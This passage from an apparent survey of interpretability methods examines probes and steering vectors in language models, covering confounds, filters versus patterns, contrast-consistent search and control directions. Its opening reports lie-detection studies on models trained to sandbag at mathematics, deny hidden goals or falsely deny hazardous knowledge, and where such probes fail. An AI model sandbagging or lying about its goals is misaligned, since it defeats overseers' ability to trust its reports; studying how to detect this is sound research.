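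A failure to transfer is equally ambiguous, because the probe may have read a stand-in all along, the model may represent the concept differently in the new setting, or the label may be wrong. One of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, and the probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on its denials. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial was not a lie. They offer a similar explanation for a model trained to promote a cloud company only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of that model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to users on the free tier.

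Training a new probe in the new setting can show whether the information is missing from the activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested lie detectors on cases where Mistral-Small-3.1-24B falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A linear probe trained on other lies had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two depths tested. Probes trained on half of these examples and tested on the other half reached 0.94 and 0.95. These scores are only an upper limit on how well a probe could detect the lie, because the new probes used activations from a follow-up question rather than from the denial itself, and both halves share the same confounds.

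The low scores are also informative, because a probe with no relevant information would probably score much closer to chance than 0.13. Whatever the original probe detects is stronger in the honest answers. This may be because denying hazardous knowledge resembles an ordinary safe refusal, while admitting it resembles misbehaviour.

If a probe fails in a new setting but a second probe trained there succeeds, we still can't tell whether the first probe relied on a stand-in for truth or the model represents truth differently in the new setting. Training one probe on both settings helps, but that probe may combine unrelated cues, as Devbunova's may have done. It therefore needs to be tested in a third setting that was not used in training and where the known stand-ins disagree with truth.

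## Agreement between extraction methods

Researchers can extract a direction from the same data with several methods and compare the results, but agreement between the methods is not a reliable test of whether the directions are correct. A linear probe and a mean difference can give very different directions when both are correct, and several methods can agree because they all found the same confound.

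### Why a probe can differ from the mean difference

The mean difference, written Δμ here, depends only on the averages of the two groups. A good classifier also takes account of how activations vary around those averages. The within-class covariance, Σ, is a table that records how much each number in the activation varies among examples with the same label, and how closely each pair of numbers varies together. If both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the score that separates them best is the projection onto the linear discriminant:

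w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance, gives less weight to directions along which examples with the same label vary a lot. Under the same assumptions, a linear probe trained by logistic regression approaches the resulting direction as the amount of training data grows.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Positive examples average one unit higher than negative ones on the first number, and the two groups have the same average on the second, so the mean difference Δμ is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The discriminant then points along (1, −0.9), about 42° from the mean difference.

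Projecting onto the mean difference gives the first number alone, on which the group averages are 1 standard deviation apart. The discriminant subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first. The averages still differ by 1, but the variance falls to

1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19

The standard deviation is now 0.44, so the averages are 2.29 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95. The second number contains no information about the concept by itself, but it shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting it cancels that noise.

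Depending on the variances, the angle between a probe and a mean difference can be anything up to 90°, so a low cosine between them is not evidence against either one.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and interpreted the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filter vectors from pattern vectors. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

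In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). Its two weights are equally large, although the second sensor records no brain signal. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, (1, 0), because relying on the filter could lead to removing the wrong tissue, while an engineer building a device that reads a patient's intentions needs the filter.

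Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert one into the other. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σₕw

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, with both groups together. In the two-number example with equal groups, this turns (1, −0.9) into (0.44, 0), which points along the mean difference. The same holds for any linear discriminant. A researcher who converts a probe into its pattern and finds that it matches the mean difference has mostly confirmed the algebra.

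Real probes behave much like this. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on activations from step-by-step reasoning. Each probe predicted whether inserting an activation into a run without such reasoning would produce the correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's weights was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

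The probe weights were also less stable than the mean differences. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained five versions of each probe on overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar. The median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean differences. Choosing a direction by its stability across data splits would therefore favour the mean difference, even where the probe is the better detector.

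A pattern is easier to interpret than a filter but just as vulnerable to confounds, because any confound in the mean difference also appears in the pattern of a probe trained to predict the labels.

### The best detector and the best steering direction

The two-number example suggests that a probe's direction may be a poor choice for steering. Moving an activation along (1, −0.9) raises the first number and lowers the second, which is rare in ordinary text because the two normally rise and fall together. Also, only part of the push goes along the direction in which the groups differ.

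Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a continuous family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance has little effect and the direction is close to the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction turns towards the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, so that they could compare models whose activations differ in scale.

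They extracted truthfulness directions from true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment directions from Yelp reviews. For each direction, they measured the AUROC on new examples and how much steering changed the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive over negative words.

Comparing directions at equal steering strength would favour those that disturb the model more in general, so Sadeghi and Becker compared them at the same level of side effect. They measured this as the average change (Kullback–Leibler divergence) in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The table shows the results at one layer in each model. The last column gives the steering effect of w(τ), which is close to the best probe, as a share of the mean difference's effect.

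| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect of w(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

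The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean differences. The best steering directions were always nearer the mean difference than the best probes were. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best range for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best range for probing. The count allows ties, so it is slightly weaker evidence of separation than it sounds.

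Most of the pattern follows if only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour. A direction's effect then depends on its cosine with the mean difference and on how hard one can push before reaching the side-effect limit. Directions near the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 and allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which was not enough to make up for the low cosines. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or more in all six cases, but were well below them in Gemma.

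It is less clear whether some intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probing and steering directions still differed in all six cases.

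A third concept, whether the model could answer a question correctly, is a partial exception, because the probe made Qwen and Gemma decline to answer about as often as the mean difference did. Fixing the side effect controls for disturbance only on neutral text, so two directions with the same score could still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) give another reason why a good detector may steer poorly: later layers hardly respond to some directions. They define a direction's capacity as how much a small step along it changes the model's next-token scores relative to one another. (Raising every score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged.) In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this sensitivity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 dimensions, around 1% of the total, and these dimensions varied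 with the text.

Across 50 concepts, mean differences had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently put weight on directions that help prediction but have little effect on the output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as mean differences, but not clearly better.

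Capacity measures how small steps along a direction affect the next few tokens. A direction with low capacity in neutral text could still matter in another context or later in a response, so low capacity does not prove that a model never uses it.

### Different methods, same contrast pairs

Agreement can mislead as much as disagreement. In the stability section's model of pair differences, the members of each pair differ by 1 in the concept and by 3 in length. If the remaining variation is spread evenly over all dimensions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, also gives this direction when it is applied to pair differences whose members were subtracted in random order.

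With enough data, the three methods agree perfectly, but the direction they find has a cosine of only 0.32 with the concept's direction. The methods calculate it differently, but the length confound affects all three because it is in the pairs they use.

### Contrast-consistent search

Some methods use no human labels, which would be useful for extracting answers from a model's activations when people do not know the answers themselves. The best-known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), by Burns and colleagues. It makes two texts from each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, which removes most of the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.

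CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues interpret as the probability that the text is true. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimises the sum over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and values of 1 and 0 give zero. The hope was that few features other than knowledge would have this structure.

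*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a classifier that detects it and has zero CCS loss. For example, a classifier can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that mention an animal, and do the reverse for all others. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. This classifier detects mentions of animals and ignores the correct answers to the questions. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

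These theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such classifier, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They compared CCS with PCA and k-means, which sorts activations into clusters.

The first experiment added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. PCA, k-means and CCS had all classified the original reviews well, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. Logistic regression with sentiment labels still worked, so the activations still encoded sentiment, but it was no longer their most prominent feature.

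In a more realistic version, each prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of an expert called Alice. The three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the sentiment of the review poorly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may detect whether the word she used matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her opinion itself.

A third experiment used questions about the topic of a text, preceded by examples in which Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. Here, comparing the methods, or even repeated runs of CCS, would have revealed a problem.

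More often the methods agreed, and Farquhar and colleagues measured how much. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more than this calculation predicts in every case tested, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Because PCA does not use the consistency condition, this agreement suggests that the condition contributes little and that both methods pick up whatever is most prominent in the contrast pairs.

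### Convergent and discriminant validity

Agreement is more informative when the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Campbell and Fiske call agreement between independent methods convergent validation. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because scores reflect the form of the test as well as the trait it is meant to measure. They also require discriminant validation, which shows that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly.

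A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of the correlations between measures of several traits, each measured by several methods. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with measures of other traits, even those that use the same method.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy ratings had a reliability of 0.82, but the classmates were probably rating their general impression of each child.

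A method for extracting a concept direction includes the contrast pairs, the source of the labels, the token position and the formula. Replacing a mean difference with a probe changes only the formula, so it varies fewer possible causes of error than using dialogues instead of single statements, or labels from a different source.

Scherbakov and colleagues extracted warmth and empathy directions from the same stories, and the two had a cosine of 0.943. When they extracted directions for a single concept from stories by two different language models, the median cosine was about 0.87. If that median is typical of warmth, the warmth direction fails the last requirement, because it is closer to the empathy direction than to the warmth direction from the other model's stories. Some of that similarity is expected, though, because warmth and empathy overlap in meaning.

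### Logical validity and plausibility

Two concept directions may be highly similar because the model conflates the concepts or because the extraction method fails to separate them. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, argue for the first explanation. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid but has an implausible conclusion. People and language models often misjudge such arguments.

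The researchers built 1,280 arguments covering every combination of valid or invalid reasoning with a plausible or implausible conclusion. In the test set, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 61% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it correctly classified 68% of those with plausible conclusions and 98% of those with implausible ones.

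Bertolazzi and colleagues extracted a validity direction from validity judgements and a plausibility direction from judgements of single statements as true or false. In two main models, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.5 to 0.6. Directions from two other binary tasks served as controls. The validity direction had cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 with a direction for which of two terms is more general, and −0.12 to −0.17 with a direction for harmlessness. In some late layers, adding the plausibility direction changed validity judgements, and adding the validity direction changed plausibility judgements. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, plausibility tended to influence validity judgements more when the two directions were more closely aligned.

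The controls show that two binary tasks do not automatically give similar directions, but they do less to rule out similarity that comes from the meaning of the answers. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, whereas picking the more general of two terms does not. The researchers took activations just before the answer, where a component for approval could be strong. This component would align the validity and plausibility directions, and steering with either could then change the answers to both tasks, even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately earlier.

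The labels are another possible source of similarity. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's own judgements to study what the model treats as valid, but these judgements depend partly on plausibility. The test accuracies imply that 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B judged valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it judged invalid. Grouping the arguments this way therefore introduces plausibility into the mean difference between the groups, and introduces more of it in models with a stronger bias. That could explain part of the relation between alignment and behaviour.

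The labels cannot explain all the alignment. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step before answering, the influence of plausibility nearly vanished, so the two groups must have been almost balanced. The directions remained similar, and across all the models, the type of prompt made no significant difference to their similarity. This result fits the idea of a shared component for approval quite well.

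Discriminant validation could help separate the explanations. Researchers could have the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from trial to trial, and group the arguments by actual validity, balancing plausibility across the groups. If the directions stayed close, this would be much better evidence that the model itself conflates the two concepts.

### Comparing steering vectors with sparse autoencoders

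A sparse autoencoder offers a method that doesn't start from contrast pairs. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each activation:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction, which is usually zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features and name each one by inspecting the texts in which it is strongest. Training uses no concept labels, so a confound in someone's contrast pairs cannot directly affect the dictionary.

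*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether steering vectors for a concept contain the feature for that concept, using 950 concepts, four ways of making the vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature ranked among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated directly from activations resembled some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors optimised by training had the largest effects on behaviour and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

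The formatting features suggest that the vectors may reflect layout, which may well have differed between the positive and negative examples. The low match is less surprising for the trained vectors, because very different vectors can change the output in the same way. Researchers have even reported nearly opposite vectors with equivalent effects.

The disagreement may also come from the dictionary. A broad concept such as sentiment could be spread over dozens of narrow features, for example for praise of food or complaints about service, with none ranking in the top 20. Features can be mislabeled, just as concept directions can. And feature strengths in a typical sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, whereas a mean difference adds the features of the positive examples and subtracts those of the negative ones.

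Even when a dictionary is accurate, some vectors should not match its directions. Those directions describe what a feature adds to an activation, so they are patterns in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, while a probe's weights are a filter. The filter and the pattern for a single concept are 42° apart in the two-number example, and the typical angle was above 70° in the probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas.

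Shukla's result shows that the vectors and the dictionary disagree, but not which of them misrepresents the concept. As a positive control, researchers could pick a dictionary feature, collect texts in which it is strong and texts in which it is absent, and compute the difference between the mean activations on the two sets. If the test failed to recover the feature from this vector, which was built to contain it, the low match for other vectors would be weak evidence about what they represent. If the test succeeded, the dictionary could still lack a suitable feature for a given concept. A second dictionary with different training could show whether that gap was particular to the first.

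## What steering shows

The tests in the earlier sections mostly compare activations with labels, so a direction for a property that merely accompanies the concept can pass them. In a steering experiment, a researcher runs the same prompt through the same model with and without a vector added along the direction. Any systematic difference between the outputs must come from the added vector, because nothing else changed. A positive result also shows that later layers respond to the direction, which no probe can show.

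Steering shows the effect of the whole vector, which may contain more than the concept it is named after. In the worked example from the section on stability, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.32 with the concept and mostly follows length. Steering with strength α moves an activation by 0.32α along the concept and by 0.95α along length. At α = 3.16, the activation moves by 1 along the concept and by 3 along length. An experimenter who scores only the concept would get the same result from a push of 1 along the concept alone. Researchers usually try several strengths and keep one that works, so they can easily miss that the mean difference needed a harder push.

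An effect with the expected sign is weak evidence in any case. For small pushes, the change in a behaviour score s is approximately

Δs ≈ α v·∇s

where ∇s, the gradient, points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Half of all directions have a positive dot product with the gradient, so a random vector has the expected sign half the time.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even a complete record of the model's outputs would not single out one steering vector. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each next-token score for a small change in each number of the activation. For small pushes,

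scores(h + αv) ≈ scores(h) + αJv

If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ has exactly the same effect as steering with v. For example, suppose activations have three numbers and the scores depend only on the first two. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) then have identical effects, although the cosine between them is 0.04.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Here, steering can identify the class that contains the direction v, but not v itself.

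The algebra is correct, but its importance depends on how large the null space is and whether it is the same across prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size indirectly, by counting the dimensions in which activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations can span at most 200 dimensions, so the count had to be low. The count also covers only variation in activations, and later layers may respond strongly to a change that ordinary text never produces. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and response. Shafran and Geva measured the response itself and found it concentrated in a few dozen dimensions, but those dimensions differed from text to text, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

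### How similar the effects were

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on five traits, including formality and sentiment. They computed a mean difference for each trait from 50 contrast pairs, steered both models with it, and scored the outputs with automatic classifiers. They compared two vectors using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated the vectors as equivalent if it was below 0.2.

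Adding a random perpendicular vector to the mean difference gave an average d of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The cosine between each mean difference and the first principal component of the same activations ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. The two sentiment vectors in Llama pointed in partly opposite directions but differed by a d of only 0.19.

Two vectors also count as equivalent if neither has much effect, and this is the simplest explanation for nearly opposite vectors having similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores against steering strength but don't report an effect size (d) for steering compared with no steering. If steering raised the sentiment score by 0.3 standard deviations, a gap of 0.19 between the vectors would be almost two-thirds of that effect.

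The length of the added vectors also matters. The perpendicular vectors had length 1, while the mean differences kept their original lengths, which Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report. If a mean difference had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6°, which is too little to expect a different result.

In a separate test, the added vectors were as long as the mean differences. Adding one changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as the mean difference had, so these vectors were far from the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the mean difference with a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone predicts a ratio below 1, because adding a vector of length L moves the activation by L, whereas swapping one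 vector of length L for another perpendicular to it moves the activation by √2 × L. If the model responded equally to every direction, with no null space, the ratio would be about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73. Those for Llama are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which could mean that Llama is insensitive to some directions.

The null-space argument is a sound warning about what steering can prove, but these experiments add little to it.

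### Matching side effects

To find out whether an effect depends on the direction, researchers compare it with the effects of control directions, usually random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Given Shafran and Geva's results on capacity, a random vector may have a smaller effect only because it disturbs the model less.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match side effects on neutral text instead, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and use the same measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

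KL = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of next token x without steering, and q(x) is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing. Luo and colleagues adjust the strength for each direction until the average divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11. If there were only two possible tokens, lowering the probability of one from 90% to 72% would give a divergence of about 0.10.

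For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength:

KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction. If the model is a quarter as sensitive to one direction as to another, the steering vector along the first must be twice as long to change the predictions by the same amount overall. When the overall changes are equal, a larger effect on the behaviour means that a larger share of the change went into that behaviour.

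### Three kinds of control direction

Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They used 128 questions with two possible answers and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two. Their steering vector, a mean difference, moved this gap by an average of 4.23 in the intended direction. They compared it with 320 control directions of each of three kinds:

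- Random directions, drawn evenly from the whole activation space.
- Random mixtures of the eight principal components along which activations vary most.
- Scrambled-label directions like Noël's, with a coin toss for each contrast pair.

The table shows the results. The cosines are with the steering vector.

| Controls | 95th percentile of effect | Controls with a larger effect than the steering vector | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of 0.5 or more | Result for average effect |
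|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | 0% | Pass |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% | Pass |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% | Fail |

The failure was narrow, with a p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. They also required the steering vector to beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst, measured by the seventh-lowest change. That change was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven of the 128 answers the wrong way. The vector failed this requirement against all three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues do not know how often a good vector would pass, so they say the result fails to establish specificity but do not treat it as evidence against it.

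To check that it was possible for a vector to pass the complete test, they later ran the test on a vector for continuing English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three results still passed under a stricter analysis that allowed for small violations of the test's assumption that the two labels in a pair are interchangeable.

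### Why scrambled labels keep part of the concept

Scrambling the labels does not remove what the pairs have in common, even though scrambled-label controls seem the fairest of the three because they use the same texts and calculation as the steering vector. In the worked example, each pair difference contains a shared part of magnitude 3.16, from the concept and length together, and noise of magnitude 10. With 100 pairs, the coin tosses typically leave about ten more labels one way than the other, so averaging shrinks both the shared part and the noise to about a tenth. When a researcher scales the result back up, its cosine with the original direction is typically about 0.30 in size, with either sign. With 10,000 pairs, both parts shrink to a hundredth and the typical cosine is the same.

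Luo and colleagues derive the general rule. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the mean difference, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the square root of the average square. A is close to the typical cosine between a single pair's difference and the mean difference. For the sycophancy vector it was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of dataset and layer, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Noël's framing pairs are an extreme case. A single task gave a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction, so a scrambled-label control would be almost exactly that direction or its reverse.

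All four controls that had larger effects than the sycophancy vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Because they were close copies of the vector, their larger effects are only weak evidence against it. Luo and colleagues kept the verdict they had committed to, but recommend that researchers report A and the cosines of their controls. For the French and toxicity vectors, they used balanced scrambling, with eight labels each way in every 16 pairs. In the worked example, this would cancel the shared part exactly.

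The effect of the 960 controls also varied with their cosine to the steering vector. Controls with cosines around 0.30 had 73% of the vector's effect on average, a measured counterpart to the worked example's 0.32. The average was 85% at a cosine of 0.49 and 97% at 0.90. Even controls perpendicular to the vector had 29% of its effect, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Direction still matters, because reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90. But the effect differs little between a cosine of 0.5 and a cosine of 1, and the meaning of a direction could change a great deal over that range. These averages mix three kinds of control and come from one behaviour in one layer.

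Luo and colleagues also built artificial vectors from the gradient of the behaviour score. The real steering vector had a cosine of only 0.15 with this gradient. The artificial vectors had the same cosine with the gradient, but their other components were unrelated to the real vector, so their cosine with the real vector should be only about 0.02. At the same KL divergence, they had an effect of 3.94, or 93% of the real vector's effect. This is much better evidence for Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion than their own experiments, because the effect is large and the side effects match.

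### Controls across four models

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength for each vector using one set of questions and measured the effect on another. Across 109 settings, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Each setting had 20 control directions of each kind.

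| Controls | Average effect (percentage points) | Settings where steering exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 | 96% |
| Scrambled labels | 0.1 | 72% |
| Random, same KL divergence | 0.3 | 84% |

Steering beat all three kinds of control on average, but the averages can mislead. A scrambled-label direction and its reverse are equally likely, so their effects tend to cancel even if each closely resembles the steering vector. The last column is more informative. In that column, the scrambled-label controls came closest to steering, as expected if they keep part of the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these controls in only 53% of settings. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because 20 controls estimate the 97.5th percentile only roughly.

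Random directions with matched side effects produced an average of 26% of the steering effect in Luo and colleagues' study but only about 3% in Raj's. One possible reason is that Raj steered each behaviour both up and down. A general disturbance that always pushes answers the same way would increase the measured effect when steering one way and reduce it when steering the other, so it would mostly cancel out.

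Together, the two studies are good evidence that steering effects depend on which direction is used. They do not show that the effects come from the concept, because a direction that mostly tracks length could pass all of these comparisons. As with probes, ruling out a confound requires a test that separates it from the concept.

### Changing the output labels

A vector can change an answer by making particular words more likely, without affecting what the model treats as correct. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with function vectors. A function vector is the average output of a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) on prompts that demonstrate a task by example. Adding the vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task, such as putting verbs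 into the past tense.

Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the assignment. A vector that represents the correct answer should favour whichever label is currently correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering changed the margin of label 0 over label 1 by −1.41 when label 0 was correct and by −0.78 when label 1 was correct. It therefore favoured label 1 both times, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and favoured label 0 by 0.48 when label 1 was correct.

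Without steering, the models followed the assignment on 93% and 70% of pairs, so they could do the task. However, the vectors came from prompts with ordinary words as answers and may not have transferred to arbitrary labels. The same design could test whether a truth direction does more than make the word "Yes" more likely.

### Changing the format

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors depend on the format of the prompts they come from. They used seven concepts, such as antonyms, in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts.

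The usual method selects the heads that most improve the model's answers. Opiełka and colleagues also used a method that selects heads whose outputs, regardless of the prompts' format, are similar for prompts about the same concept and different for prompts about different concepts. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In each of four models, the two methods' top ten heads had at most one in common.

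They then steered Llama 3.1 70B on prompts that mixed examples of English antonyms with translations into French. For the word "salty", the unsteered model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when they added an antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
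| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean sweet. The function vector from French prompts therefore contains the antonym relation but also pushes the output towards French. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly produces the bracket that comes before an answer letter. A researcher who tested either vector only in its original format would see a strong effect and could easily conclude that it represents antonyms in general.

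Concept vectors are more consistent but weaker, and had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept. The heads that best track a concept are therefore not the ones that contribute most to the answer. Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for their similarity across these same formats, which accounts for some of the consistency.

Raj found a similar dependence on format with mean-difference vectors. Raj tuned the vectors on questions with two answer choices, then asked the models to write free-form replies. Another language model rated how strongly the replies showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

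| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose by the same amount whichever way Raj steered, which looks more like general disruption than control over a concept. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgements.

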